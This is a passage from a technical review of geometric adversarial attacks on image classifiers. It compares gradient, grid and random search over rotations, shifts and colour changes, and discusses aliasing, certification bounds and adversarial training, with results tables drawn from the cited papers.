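The loss also has many local maxima in pixel space, but gradient search does well there. Engstrom and colleagues conjecture, but do not test, that gradient search struggles with transformations because they have so few parameters. They write that the "low-dimensional problem structure seems to make non-concavity a crucial obstacle".

An uphill search continues only if some direction leads uphill from its current point, so it cannot cross a dip first to find a way around it. In the earlier four-pixel row, the search got stuck at the lower peak. If the attacker could also change the brightness, and brightening the image raised the loss there, the search would continue. The more parameters the attacker can change, the more likely it is that changing at least one of them will raise the loss.

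A rough calculation shows how strong this effect could be. At a point where all the slopes are zero, the loss may curve up or down along each independent direction, and the point is a maximum only if the loss curves down along all of them. Suppose each direction had an equal chance of curving up or down, regardless of the others. With three parameters, one such point in eight would be a maximum. With the 2,048 parameters of a flow field on CIFAR-10, one in 2^2048 would be. Real curvatures don't meet these assumptions, so the numbers only illustrate the argument.

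Flow fields seem to support the conjecture. stAdv uses the same bilinear sampler as the rotation attack and fools undefended networks almost every time. However, flow attacks also move pixels much less, often by less than one pixel, so the gradient changes little over the distance moved. Their success could be due to these short distances as much as to the number of parameters.

Colour changes avoid that complication because they don't move pixels. In the *TSS* experiments, PGD overtook random search once contrast could vary along with brightness. This fits the conjecture, but there is a simpler explanation. Random search may have become worse, without gradient search getting any better at escaping low peaks, because a hundred random values cover two parameters much more thinly than one.

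A similar objection applies to the colour curves of Zhao and colleagues. Their gradient attack grew stronger when the curves had more pieces, but perhaps only because the extra pieces allowed more damaging curves.

Poses of 3D objects are evidence against a strong version of the conjecture. A pose has only six parameters, yet the finite-difference search by Alcorn and colleagues usually reached its target label. Random sampling gave the search a better starting point, and finite differences can step over very small ripples in the loss. Even so, having few parameters is clearly not enough to make local search fail. The CIFAR-10 network trained on pixel attacks supports the same conclusion with only three parameters.

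A cleaner test would restrict a flow attack to combinations of a few fixed, randomly chosen flow fields. The experimenter could use three fields, then 30, then 300, while keeping the images, sampler, classifier and maximum displacement the same. With three fields, a fine grid search would also find the true maximum loss. If the attack usually got stuck with three fields but rarely with 300, the number of parameters would be the likely reason.

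### Changing the sampler and the classifier separately

Two comparisons would separate the sampler's effect on the jaggedness from the classifier's. The first would replace bilinear interpolation with a sampler that does not blur, keeping the classifier fixed, and the second would replace the classifier with one free of aliasing, keeping the sampler fixed. For each combination, evaluating the loss on a fine grid would show the number and height of its peaks, and running a gradient search from many starting points would show how often the search gets stuck at one.

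In *Alias-Free Convnets*, Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023) came close to running this experiment for shifts. They modified ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, to remove all aliasing. Before each downsampling, their version filters out detail that the coarser grid cannot represent.

Activation functions need separate treatment because they create new frequencies. Squaring a wave of frequency ω, for example, produces a wave of frequency 2ω. ReLU and similar functions create arbitrarily high frequencies, which no finite grid can fully represent. Michaeli and colleagues replaced them with polynomials of degree 2, which at most double the frequency. Their network applies these polynomials on a finer grid that can represent the new frequencies, then filters out those too high for the original grid.

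For the sampler, they used sinc interpolation, which computes each value from the entire row and keeps every pattern that the grid can represent at full strength. The shifts wrapped around, so nothing left the picture. They tried every shift in a set and counted an image as correct only if the network labelled all the shifted versions correctly:

| Network | Untouched | Whole-pixel shifts | Half-pixel steps | Fractions up to one pixel |
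|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 82.12% | 76.63% | 73.65% | 77.82% |
| ConvNeXt with adaptive sampling | 82.11% | 82.11% | 79.68% | 76.31% |
| Alias-free ConvNeXt | 81.04% | 81.04% | 81.04% | 81.04% |

The first two sets include shifts of up to 31 pixels. The last contains only shifts of one pixel or a fraction of a pixel, such as 1/12 or 3/7, in each direction.

The sampler does not blur here, so the ordinary network's drop in accuracy comes from the classifier. Movements of at most one pixel lower its accuracy by more than four points.

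The network with adaptive sampling selects which positions to keep based on the feature values, so whole-pixel shifts don't change its scores. The scores can still change between whole pixels, and they drop by almost six points within a single pixel. A grid with whole-pixel steps would miss this weakness.

The network's intermediate versions show where the aliasing arises. After a random half-pixel shift, the ordinary network predicted the same label 92.0% of the time. Filtering before downsampling, adjusting the first layer and switching to polynomials raised this to 97.3%. The rate reached 100% only when the polynomials were computed on the finer grid, so blurring before strided layers removes much, but not all, of the problem.

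Michaeli and colleagues then switched to bilinear interpolation. They surrounded each image with eight black pixels and shifted it by at most eight, so again no part of the image was lost. The alias-free network was no longer perfectly invariant, which they attribute to the interpolation. This is direct evidence that the sampler can change predictions even when the classifier has no aliasing. The network still scored more than 4% higher than the other two on the largest grid, although it scores about a point lower on untouched images. For shifts, then, both the sampler and aliasing in the classifier contribute to the jaggedness, and removing aliasing helps even with the sampler that attackers normally use.

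They also found that ordinary networks become more sensitive to shifts when noise, blur or other defects corrupt the images. Under the worst corruption, shifts of up to one pixel reduced accuracy by as much as 23% in relative terms, compared with 5% under mild corruption. Azulay and Weiss argue that training on shifted images makes a network stable only for images like those it trained on. A rotated image with black corners is also unlike most training images, which might help explain why rotations and shifts do much more damage together than separately.

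### Transformers and the missing rotation test

Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare them with one another, have similar problems. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) redesigned a transformer called XCiT along the same lines and tested it with sinc interpolation and wraparound shifts. Under whole-pixel shifts of up to six pixels, the accuracy of the smallest XCiT fell from 70.4% to 50.9%, while the alias-free version's fell only from 70.5% to 69.9%. For a larger pair, accuracy fell from 82.0% to 70.9% with the original design and from 81.8% to 81.3% with the alias-free one.

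The alias-free transformer was also the most robust of the networks they compared under bilinear shifts of up to one pixel. A plain vision transformer did surprisingly well, better than three designs that borrow ideas from convolutional networks, yet it lost the most accuracy when the camera frame moved by whole pixels. Evidently, a network can tolerate small movements and interpolation blur fairly well and still lose accuracy under larger movements.

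Michaeli and colleagues and Michaeli and Soudry both used grid search and reported accuracy, but neither paper ran a gradient attack or reported the shape of the loss. Testing gradient search over shifts on a perfectly shift-invariant network would reveal little, because the loss is flat and there are no errors to find. Rotation would be more informative, since removing aliasing does not make a network invariant to it. If gradient search over angles came much closer to matching grid search on an alias-free network than on an ordinary one, aliasing would be a major reason for the failure Engstrom and colleagues observed.

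Before running such a test, the experimenter would have to remove the finest diagonal detail from every image, or the supposedly ideal sinc sampler would add its own bumps to the loss. A square pixel grid can hold finer detail along its diagonals than along its rows and columns. Rotating an image turns some of that diagonal detail towards the rows, where it no longer fits, so even sinc interpolation causes aliasing. At 30°, this affects about 15% of the frequencies that the grid can represent.

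## What makes the gradient search stronger, and how can its result be checked?

An attacker cannot remove the aliasing from someone else's classifier, but can adapt the search to a jagged loss. The simplest way is to rerun the search from another random starting point.

### Restarts and their cost

If one run finds an error with probability p, then n independent runs find at least one with probability

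1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each run succeeds independently with probability p = 0.3, the chance of at least one success is 83% in five runs and 97% in ten. With p = 0.02, the chance is only 18% in ten runs, and reaching 95% takes 149 runs.

The formula applies to one image at a time, because p is the share of starting points from which the search reaches an error on that image. Using an average p over many images overestimates the attack's success rate. Suppose p is 0.6 for half of the images and zero for the other half. The average is 0.3, so the formula predicts errors on 97% of images after ten runs. The actual figure never exceeds 50%, however many runs are made.

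The rotation attacks in *TSS* level off as starts are added. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, PGD did no better with 100 starts than with 50. Yet trying 100 random angles succeeded on at least 1.6% of the images that 100 PGD runs had failed on, so PGD had not found the worst case.

Restarts are also expensive. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that training on the worst of ten random transformations takes roughly six times as long as ordinary training, which implies that a backward pass takes about as long as a forward pass. On that basis, their attacks cost this much per image:

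| Search | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-of-10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| One gradient run | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Grid | 775 | 0 | 775 |
| Ten gradient runs | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |

Two gradient runs take more compute than searching the whole grid. A single run is worthwhile only if it finds errors more often than 400 random draws would. If 1% of the allowed settings cause an error, 400 draws find one of them 98% of the time, so a gradient search could hardly do better. If only 0.1% do, the draws succeed 33% of the time, and a good gradient search could improve on that.

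The shorter a gradient run is, the fewer random draws the same computation allows. A ten-step run takes 20 passes, and 20 random draws find a region covering 1% of the search space only 18% of the time. Many short runs therefore look like a better use of computation than a few long ones, as long as ten steps are enough to reach the nearest local maximum. Random draws still have a practical advantage because a graphics processor can evaluate hundreds of them at once, whereas each gradient step has to wait for the one before.

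### Refining the best of a coarse search

Random restarts use as much computation on poor starting points as on promising ones. A hybrid search first tests a coarse grid or a batch of random settings, then follows the gradient from the best few.

The row of four pixels with values 0, 10, 2 and 8 shows why starting gradient ascent from the best point of a coarse search can work. A coarse search of positions 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 finds losses of 5, 6 and 5. Starting from 1.5, which has the highest loss, gradient ascent follows the slope of −8 left to the highest peak, at position 1. From a random start, it would miss that peak a third of the time.

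With three parameters, five values of each give 125 grid points. Ten gradient steps from each of the five best points add another 100 passes. The total is 225, less than a third of the passes needed for the 775-point grid. If the attacker counts every error found along the way, the result can't be worse than the coarse search alone. The five starting points should come from different parts of the box, since otherwise they may all lead to the same local maximum.

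PGD with random restarts is the crudest version of this hybrid, and *TSS* has measured it on combined changes of angle and brightness. These are the accuracies left on ordinary networks:

| Dataset and limits | PGD, 10 starts | PGD, 100 starts | Random, 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ±10° and ±10% brightness | 57.8% | 56.8% | 59.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ±30° and ±20% brightness | 12.2% | 9.0% | 13.0% |
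| MNIST, ±50° and ±20% brightness | 13.4% | 12.6% | 11.0% |

On CIFAR-10, following the gradient from ten random settings found more errors than trying 100 random settings. On MNIST it did not, even with 100 starts, possibly because the MNIST loss has large flat regions.

For rotations combined with shifts, no published work seems to compare a coarse grid plus refinement with a fine grid that uses the same compute. The finer grid that Yang and colleagues ran lowered accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points more than the 775-point grid, so refining a full grid would probably reduce accuracy only slightly further on networks like theirs. Refinement should help more after a much coarser search.

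### A sampler that looks further

Restarts leave the gradient itself unchanged. Jiang and colleagues replaced the bilinear slope, which depends on at most four input pixels, with one from a wider neighbourhood. Their method, linearized multi-sampling, computes the slope for each output pixel as follows:

1. Draw eight random positions around the output pixel, with a typical offset of one output pixel.
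2. Map these positions into the input image with the current transformation, and read the brightness at each one by bilinear interpolation.
3. Fit a sloping plane to the brightness values by least squares, and use its slope in place of dV/du and dV/dv.

In the row of four pixels, the bilinear slope at position 2.2 is +6, so a search there moves toward the lower peak, at position 3. Suppose the sampler instead draws positions 1.0, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.0, where the values are 10, 6, 5 and 8. The best-fitting straight line through these points has a slope of −1, so the search moves toward the higher peak.

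The method scatters the sample positions in the output image, so their spread in the input depends on the transformation. If the transformation shrinks the picture to a quarter of its width, the samples spread over several input pixels. If it enlarges the picture, all eight may land inside one input pixel, and the fit becomes unstable. Jiang and colleagues therefore add a second random offset, about one input pixel in size, after mapping the positions to the input.

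The sampler was tested on image alignment, where the search has to recover a random rotation, shift and change of scale. The standard deviation was 45° for rotations and a tenth of the image's width for shifts. Over 80 trials per setting, the wider sampler recovered the transformation more often than bilinear sampling did, even when the images weren't shrunk. The advantage was greatest on natural photographs. When the search used images shrunk to an eighth of their original size, bilinear sampling broke down on every dataset.

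The sampler also helped when a spatial transformer prepared photographs of German road signs for a small classifier. The classifier's error rate fell from 6.29% to 6.08% at full size, and from 15.31% to 10.89% when the transformer's output was an eighth of the original size. On MNIST digits, which have little texture, both samplers gave an error rate of 1.4%.

The method runs at 67% of the speed of bilinear sampling in the forward pass and 40% in the backward pass. An attack would slow down much less, because most of its time goes into the classifier. If sampling takes 5% of an attack step's time, running all of it at 40% speed lengthens the step by only 7.5%.

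Jiang and colleagues tested alignment and classification, not attacks, and an attacker would probably benefit less. Rotations and shifts do not shrink the picture, so the samples reach only a pixel or two, while even one degree of rotation moves the corners of a large image further. The attacker could scatter the samples more widely, but in the alignment tests this made the final result less accurate and the sampled image blurrier. With wider scattering, the attacker would need to check the result with the ordinary sampler.

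A more basic limitation is that the method changes only dx′/dφ. The other factor, dL/dx′, still describes the classifier's response to tiny changes in the current image. When aliasing in the classifier causes the low peaks, improving dx′/dφ does not remove them.

### Averaging the loss over nearby settings

Smoothing the loss itself deals with both factors together. Write L(φ) for the loss at parameters φ, and let ε hold one independent standard normal random number per parameter. The smoothed loss is

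L_σ(φ) = average of L(φ + σε).

In practice each parameter needs its own σ, say 2° for the angle and 0.3 pixels for the shifts.

The attacker can estimate the gradient of L_σ in two ways. One is to draw several settings around φ, backpropagate at each one and average the gradients. This works if L is continuous and has a slope almost everywhere, as it does with bilinear interpolation.

The other way uses only loss values. With z = φ + σε, the smoothed loss is the integral of L(z) q(z − φ) over all z, where q is the bell curve of the noise. Here φ appears only inside q, and differentiating q(z − φ) with respect to φ multiplies it by (z − φ)/σ². Since z − φ equals σε,

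dL_σ/dφ = average of L(φ + σε) · ε/σ.

Suppose the angle is 10°, σ is 2°, and the two draws are ε = 1 and ε = −1. If the loss is 1.4 at 12° and 0.6 at 8°, the estimate is (1.4 − 0.6)/2/2 = 0.2 per degree. This method still works when the loss has jumps, as with rounding to the nearest pixel or an ordinary renderer, where backpropagation would give a gradient of zero for every draw. Its estimates are usually noisier than backpropagation's, but subtracting the average loss from every value first reduces the noise.

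The example gives the same answer as a finite difference between 8° and 12°. A finite difference between φ − h and φ + h exactly equals the slope of the loss averaged evenly over that interval, so using a wide finite difference amounts to smoothing the loss with a flat window instead of a bell curve. With three parameters, this method takes six forward passes per step, so 129 steps take about as many passes as the 775-point grid.

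Smoothing removes false peaks, but it can also remove the true one. Gaussian smoothing with standard deviation σ shrinks a ripple of period P by the factor exp(−2π²σ²/P²). It lowers a bell-shaped peak of height H and standard deviation w to H · w/√(w² + σ²). Suppose the loss over the angle has ripples with a period of 2°, a broad hill of height 0.6 and width 8°, and far from it a narrow peak of height 3 and width 0.5°. The network must classify the image correctly at the top of the broad hill, where the loss is below 0.69, and incorrectly at the top of the narrow peak, where the loss is above 2.3, the threshold for ten labels.

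| Noise σ | Share of ripple left | Narrow peak | Broad hill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 3.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.5° | 29% | 2.12 | 0.60 |
| 1° | 0.7% | 1.34 | 0.60 |
| 3° | 0% | 0.49 | 0.56 |

At σ = 1°, the ripples are gone, but the narrow peak is still higher than the broad hill. At σ = 3°, the hill is higher, so the search would settle where the network is right. Smoothing lowers narrow peaks more when there are more parameters. A peak as wide as the noise in each direction keeps 71% of its height with one parameter and 35% with three.

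The usual compromise is to start with a large σ and reduce it during the search. The attacker should also check the label at every sampled setting, because each one is a random try for which the search has already run a forward pass.

No one seems to have tested parameter smoothing directly on rotations and shifts. The closest evidence comes from 3D scenes, where attacks using finite differences hit their targets more often than attacks using gradients from a differentiable renderer. ViewFool's sampled search, also in 3D scenes, is a form of smoothing with an adjustable width.

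An older, related method blurs the picture and then gradually sharpens it. This suits image alignment, but in an attack the classifier sees blurred pictures unlike those it trained on, so a high loss on the blurred picture may not mean a high loss on the sharp one. Jiang and colleagues used a sampler that combined three levels of blur as a baseline for their road-sign classifier. Its error rate was higher than that of bilinear sampling at full size (6.83% against 6.29%) and only slightly lower at an eighth of the size (15.00% against 15.31%).

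### Bounding what an attack can miss

None of these searches shows how many vulnerable images it has missed. As with flow fields, a certificate can give an upper bound by proving that no allowed setting changes an image's label. Images neither broken by the attack nor covered by the certificate are unresolved, and their share of all images is the most that the attack can have missed.

The margin is the highest wrong score minus the correct score, so a negative margin means a correct answer. A bound on how fast the margin changes with the angle is enough for a simple certificate. Suppose the margin is at most −1.5 at every angle on a 2° grid and provably never changes by more than 1 per degree. Every angle is within 1° of a grid point, so the margin is at most −0.5 everywhere and the image is safe. If the proven limit were 2 per degree, the bound on the margin would be +0.5, which doesn't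 rule out a wrong answer, though a finer grid might.

It is hard to find a valid limit that isn't uselessly large. For a neural network, computing the smallest valid limit exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by bounding the pixels first. Its system, DeepG, encloses each pixel's value between two straight lines, or planes if there are several parameters. A separate program then follows these ranges through the network.

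One DeepG example follows a single pixel of an MNIST digit as the angle φ goes from 0 to 45°, or 0.79 radians. At five sampled angles, the pixel's value falls from 0.98 to 0.44. Linear programming finds the line 1.07 − 0.90φ, which lies close beneath all five samples but may rise above the true curve between them. DeepG therefore looks for the largest violation, meaning the furthest the line rises above the curve. It repeatedly splits the range of angles and bounds the violation in each part by its value at the midpoint plus the most it could increase from there. The result here is 0.08, with a tolerance of 0.02. Lowering the line by the sum of the two, 0.10, gives 0.97 − 0.90φ, which is a valid lower bound at every angle.

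Balunović and colleagues compared the certificates with an attack that tried 100 random transformations. These are shares of the images that the networks classified correctly when untouched:

| Dataset and allowed changes | Broken | Certified | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 10° | 10.8% | 87.8% | 1.4% |
| MNIST, rotation up to 30° | 0.0% | 87.8% | 12.2% |
| MNIST, shifts up to 2 pixels each way | 1.0% | 77.0% | 22.0% |
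| CIFAR-10, rotation up to 2° and shearing up to 2% | 5.6% | 54.2% | 40.2% |
| MNIST, rotation, scaling, contrast and brightness | 0.0% | 34.0% | 66.0% |

In the first row, 100 random tries missed errors on at most 1.4% of the images, so a better search could have found few more. The last row gives almost no information about the attack. The table alone does not show whether an unresolved image has an undiscovered error or just a loose bound.

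Tightening the bound can show that an uncertified image is in fact robust. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) rewrote DeepG's calculations as direct formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. They tested an MNIST network that classified 98 of 100 unmodified digits correctly. For rotations up to 30°, they certified 86 digits when they split the range into 6° intervals and all 98 when they used 1° intervals. The other 12 had therefore failed certification only because the bound was loose, and no rotation attack within 30° can succeed on them.

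The new version took 0.40 seconds per digit, while the original DeepG took 211 seconds on an ordinary processor for the same result. On harder data, many images remain uncertified. Cohen and colleagues certified 65% of images against rotations up to 10° on a CIFAR-10 network with 74% accuracy. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, they certified 18% against rotations up to 5°, using a network not specially trained for rotations.

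Training also affects these gaps. For shifts of up to 2 pixels on MNIST, Balunović and colleagues certified 12% of images on a network with standard training, while random tries found errors on 52%. After training on both pixel attacks and random shifts, 77% were certified and random tries found errors on 1%. Certificates are therefore loosest on networks with standard training, where gradient search also missed most of the errors.

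### Certificates from random noise

*TSS* certifies larger networks by changing what it certifies. It wraps the network in a smoothed classifier, which adds random noise to the pixels many times and averages the predictions. (The noise here is in the pixels and protects the classifier, whereas the noise in the previous method was in the parameters and helped the attacker.) If the top label has probability at least p_A under noise of size σ and every other label at most p_B, the prediction cannot change until the image has moved a Euclidean distance of

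R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.64.

To cover every angle, *TSS* runs the smoothed classifier at a finite list of angles and proves that every rotated image in between lies within R of an image at a listed angle. Because of interpolation, rotating a picture by 15° twice does not give the same pixels as rotating it once by 30°, so the method measures the distances at many intermediate angles rather than adding up angles. It then adds a margin for the fastest possible change between those measurements. On CIFAR-10 it uses 556 listed angles and 200 measurements in each gap. The measurements don't use the classifier, which saves a lot of computation, because each listed angle may require classifying 10,000 noisy copies of the image.

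The certificates are statistical, with a 0.1% chance of error. These are the certified accuracies next to the lowest accuracies that the main attacks achieved:

| Dataset and limit | Certified | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±50° | 97.4% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±30° | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| ImageNet, rotation ±30° | 30.4% | 37.8% |
| CIFAR-10, brightness ±40% | 87.0% | 87.2% |
| ImageNet, brightness ±40% | 70.0% | 70.4% |

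The gaps for brightness are tiny. Two brightness changes combine into one, so *TSS* can randomise the brightness directly and needs no margin for interpolation.

Wang and colleagues' grid search reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 66.4%, which lowers the upper end of the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy. About half of the original gap therefore came from errors that the earlier attack had missed. The split is approximate because Wang and colleagues measured 81.2% accuracy on unmodified images, while *TSS* reports 82.6%.

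The smoothed ImageNet classifier for rotations gets only 46.2% of untouched images right, compared with 74.4% for the ordinary network, and certifying one image takes about 39 minutes. The certificate also holds only for the smoothed classifier, so it does not measure how much a gradient attack misses on the ordinary network inside it.

### A global search with an estimated bound

GeoRobust, a search method by Wang and colleagues, starts by evaluating the centre of the box of allowed settings. It cuts the box into thirds along its longest sides and evaluates the new centres. It then picks the parts that could contain the worst case, either because the network does badly at their centres or because they are still large and unexplored, and cuts those again. Unlike a gradient search, it can't get permanently stuck at a local optimum, because it eventually divides every part.

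For transformations with a single parameter, tested on CIFAR-10 and MNIST networks, the method needed 244 evaluations on average to match the accuracy found by a grid of 2,000 points. For rotation, shifts and scaling together on an ImageNet ResNet-50, about 1,300 evaluations in 4.5 seconds reduced accuracy to the same level as 100,000 grid points in 251 seconds.

GeoRobust also estimates how much worse the true worst case could be. It assumes that the loss around the worst point found changes no faster than the steepest slope between any two settings it has compared. Across 18 ImageNet classifiers, the accuracy it calls "verified" was between 1.6 and 22.9 points below the accuracy under its own attack, with a median gap of 6.5. The ResNet-50 had the largest gap, with 54.0% accuracy under attack and 31.1% verified.

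"Verified" is too strong a word here, because the steepest slope between sampled points can be far gentler than the steepest slope anywhere, and a failure region narrower than the spacing between samples would not affect the estimate. Wang and colleagues prove that the search eventually converges. After T rounds, its distance from the worst case is less than K · (T + 1)^(−1/n), where n is the number of parameters and K is the true steepest slope over the rescaled box. With four parameters, halving this bound takes 16 times as many rounds. Their ImageNet runs stopped after at most 150 rounds, and K is unknown, so the estimate is a useful warning sign but not a guarantee.

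### Newer bounds for moving cameras

Recent work extends certificates beyond flat rotations and shifts. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) treats systems that steer from camera images, in which several objects may each undergo several transformations. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) bounds the pixel values as a camera turns or moves in front of a flat scene. These are the shares of cases it proved safe for camera turns of up to 5°:

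| Camera turn | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Road signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw | 25% | 7% | 0% |

Roll rotates the picture, while pitch and yaw distort its perspective. The paper concludes that even networks trained on pixel attacks can be highly vulnerable to such changes, but the low percentages alone do not establish this. For example, 178 checks ran out of time across all the camera changes tested on the road-sign networks. Only an attack that finds errors at those camera angles would show how many of the unproven cases are real failures.

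## Is a weak gradient attack still useful for training?

Gradient search misses most of the errors that a grid search finds, but it can still produce useful training images. Yang and colleagues trained some networks on images from a five-step gradient search and others on worst-of-10 images, then tested them all with a grid search. The gradient-trained networks did better only when training also penalised changes in the network's scores as the image moved.

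### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training puts one optimisation inside another. With w for the network's weights, the aim is to

minimise over w: average over all images of [max over φ in S of L(f_w(T(x; φ)), y)].

The inner search looks for a transformation that gives the current network a high loss. The outer step then trains on the transformed image as usual, adjusting the weights to lower the loss. The search has to run again each time an image is used, because the weights have changed since the last time.

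An exhaustive inner search would take too much computation during training. Yang and colleagues train on CIFAR-10 for 80,000 steps of 64 images each, or about 5 million images in total. Evaluating a 775-point grid for each image would take about 4 billion forward passes.

Engstrom and colleagues ruled out grid search because it takes too much computation, and gradients because they expected the search to get stuck at poor local maxima. They instead trained on the worst of ten random transformations of each image. Compared with training on one random transformation per image, worst-of-10 raised accuracy against a grid-search attack from 58.9% to 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 32.9% to 52.8% on ImageNet. On ImageNet it also raised accuracy on unmodified images, from 66.0% to 76.1%. They conjectured that a more reliable search for the worst transformation during training would help further.

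### A penalty changes the ranking

Yang and colleagues compared worst-of-10 with S-PGD, their gradient search that starts from a random point and takes five steps of 0.3° and 0.03 pixels. They used a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100.

They also trained most of their networks with adversarial logit pairing (ALP), which adds a penalty for the squared differences between the network's logits on the original image and on the transformed one. If "cat" and "truck" have logits of 7 and 3 on the original image and 5 and 4 after a rotation, the penalty is 2² + 1² = 5, multiplied by a chosen weight. The network predicts "cat" both times, so the penalty applies even to rotations that cause no error.

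Another penalty uses the KL divergence, which measures how much two lists of probabilities differ. With this penalty, the inner search looks for the transformation that changes the output most, rather than the one with the highest loss.

These are the accuracies under the 775-point grid, averaged over five training runs:

| Dataset and penalty | One random draw | Worst-of-10 | S-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
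| CIFAR-10, none | 58.29% | 71.17% | 69.74% |
| CIFAR-10, ALP | 71.49% | 75.90% | 77.80% |
| CIFAR-10, KL | 73.50% | 77.34% | 78.89% |
| SVHN, none | 82.60% | 90.35% | 87.29% |
| SVHN, ALP | 90.48% | 92.04% | 92.32% |
| SVHN, KL | 90.69% | 92.27% | 92.62% |
| CIFAR-100, none | 28.53% | 38.21% | 37.87% |
| CIFAR-100, ALP | – | 49.30% | 52.58% |

Worst-of-10 trained the better network on all three datasets when no penalty was used. Adding a penalty put S-PGD ahead by 1.6 to 3.3 points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but by less than half a point on SVHN. The SVHN difference with ALP could easily be chance, given the reported standard errors. The published conference version by Yang and colleagues gives slightly different CIFAR-10 figures for ALP, 77.68% and 75.67%, but the gap is practically the same.

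The CIFAR-10 result without a penalty is less certain, because another table in the preprint lists the worst-of-10 network at 70.35%, only 0.6 points above S-PGD. On SVHN the corresponding figure is 89.75%, still a gap of 2.5 points.

The KL penalty matters more than the choice of search method. On CIFAR-10, training on one random transformation with the penalty produced a better network than training on the worst of 10 random transformations without it.

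S-PGD and worst-of-10 need similar numbers of passes through the network. Counting the weight update, S-PGD takes six forward and six backward passes per image, and worst-of-10 takes ten forward and one backward. But Yang and colleagues found that S-PGD took about as long as worst-of-20, perhaps because its steps have to run one after another.

S-PGD mostly kept its lead over worst-of-20 as well. With ALP, worst-of-20 reached 76.78% on CIFAR-10 and 49.98% on CIFAR-100, and it matched S-PGD on SVHN. Increasing the draws from ten to 20 never gained a full percentage point, although Yang and colleagues report that it roughly tripled the training time. Drawing more random transformations is thus a poor way to get the improvement that Engstrom and colleagues hoped for.

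### Flow fields combined with pixel attacks

Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Joint Adversarial Training*, trained networks on a flow field and a pixel attack at the same time. The altered image is

T(x; ω) + δ,

where the flow ω moves each pixel by at most 0.3 pixels and δ changes each colour value by at most 8/255.

Each step of their search first updates the flow, changing every pixel's displacement by the same distance in its own gradient direction. It then warps the original image with the new flow, runs the network again and updates δ. Training with both updates computed from a single run produced a much less robust network, with 23.8% accuracy under the joint attack instead of 53.1%.

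They tested a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 20-step gradient attacks on the pixels, on the flow, and on both together:

| Training | Untouched | Pixel | Flow | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Pixel, several steps | 85.7% | 44.9% | 45.6% | 11.6% |
| Flow, several steps | 91.0% | 18.7% | 70.8% | 13.4% |
| Joint, several steps | 76.4% | 50.4% | 60.2% | 29.6% |
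| Pixel, one step | 91.1% | 58.4% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| Flow, one step | 94.1% | 35.8% | 65.7% | 30.5% |
| Joint, one step | 92.1% | 64.0% | 68.0% | 53.1% |

Joint training helped most against the joint attack, and a one-step inner search worked better than a five-step one. The number of steps may not be the only reason, because in the pixel rows only the one-step version pushed each image towards a chosen wrong label and softened the correct labels.

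The one-step networks may also be less robust than they appear. When Zhang and Wang ran the pixel attack for 100 steps instead of 20, the jointly trained network's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 52.7%. The network from the single-run variant scored 95.5% after a one-step pixel attack, compared with 91.8% on untouched images, which suggests that a single gradient step no longer moved images towards misclassification.

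Zhang and Wang also tested attack images computed on a second, jointly trained network, but these were less effective than direct attacks. They did not test random search or rotations, so a different search could lower these figures further.

### Composite colour and rotation attacks

Hsiung and colleagues trained on their composite of colour changes, rotation and a pixel attack. Training from scratch was unstable, so they started from networks already trained on pixel attacks. The inner search took seven gradient steps per component. They tested with ten steps of the same attack, which gave these accuracies for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10:

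| Training | Untouched | Colour and rotation | Colour, rotation and pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 44.2% | 0.0% |
| Pixel attacks | 87.0% | 21.3% | 3.7% |
| Composite, random order | 82.3% | 66.0% | 18.8% |
| Composite, learned order | 82.1% | 66.6% | 21.8% |

Both attacks in the table used a learned order of components. Training with the learned order hardly helped against colour and rotation, and on a wide ResNet the random order produced a better network (67.8% versus 66.7%). But the learned order helped by two to three points when the attack included pixel changes.

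Training the ResNet-50 on eight graphics processors took 28 hours with the learned order and 16 with a random one, so Hsiung and colleagues used only random orders on ImageNet. This composite training raised accuracy under colour changes and rotation from 20.6% to 38.9%, but accuracy on untouched images was 60.0%, compared with 76.1% for standard training.

A network tested only with the attack it was trained against may look more robust than it is, as Yang and colleagues' networks did under S-PGD. The same concern applies to pixel attacks. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) treats robustness to PGD as insufficient evidence and adds a random search that doesn't use the gradient.

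### Why might a weak search train well?

Yang and colleagues call S-PGD a very weak attack but a very effective way to train, and they do not explain in their appendix how it can be both. They note there only that grid search is too slow for training, so the best attack available for training is not the best one for testing.

One of their theorems suggests why the inner search might matter less once there is a penalty. A network is invariant if it gives the same output for every allowed version of an image. The theorem shows that if the network can represent every invariant function, all solutions that minimise the worst-case loss are invariant. It also shows that the invariant function with the lowest ordinary loss minimises the worst-case loss. If the scores are the same at every angle, so is the loss, and searching for the worst angle makes no difference.

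In principle, random transformations could lead to the same solution, because if the average squared difference is zero, differences can occur only at a negligible set of angles. But real training has limited data and reduces the penalty without eliminating it. The theorem also assumes that no image belongs to two different sets of transformed pictures, and it doesn't predict which search will do best on CIFAR-10.

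S-PGD's short reach suggests another explanation. If each step has a fixed length, the search ends within 1.5° and 0.15 pixels of its random starting point φ₀. Over such a short distance, the loss at the end is roughly

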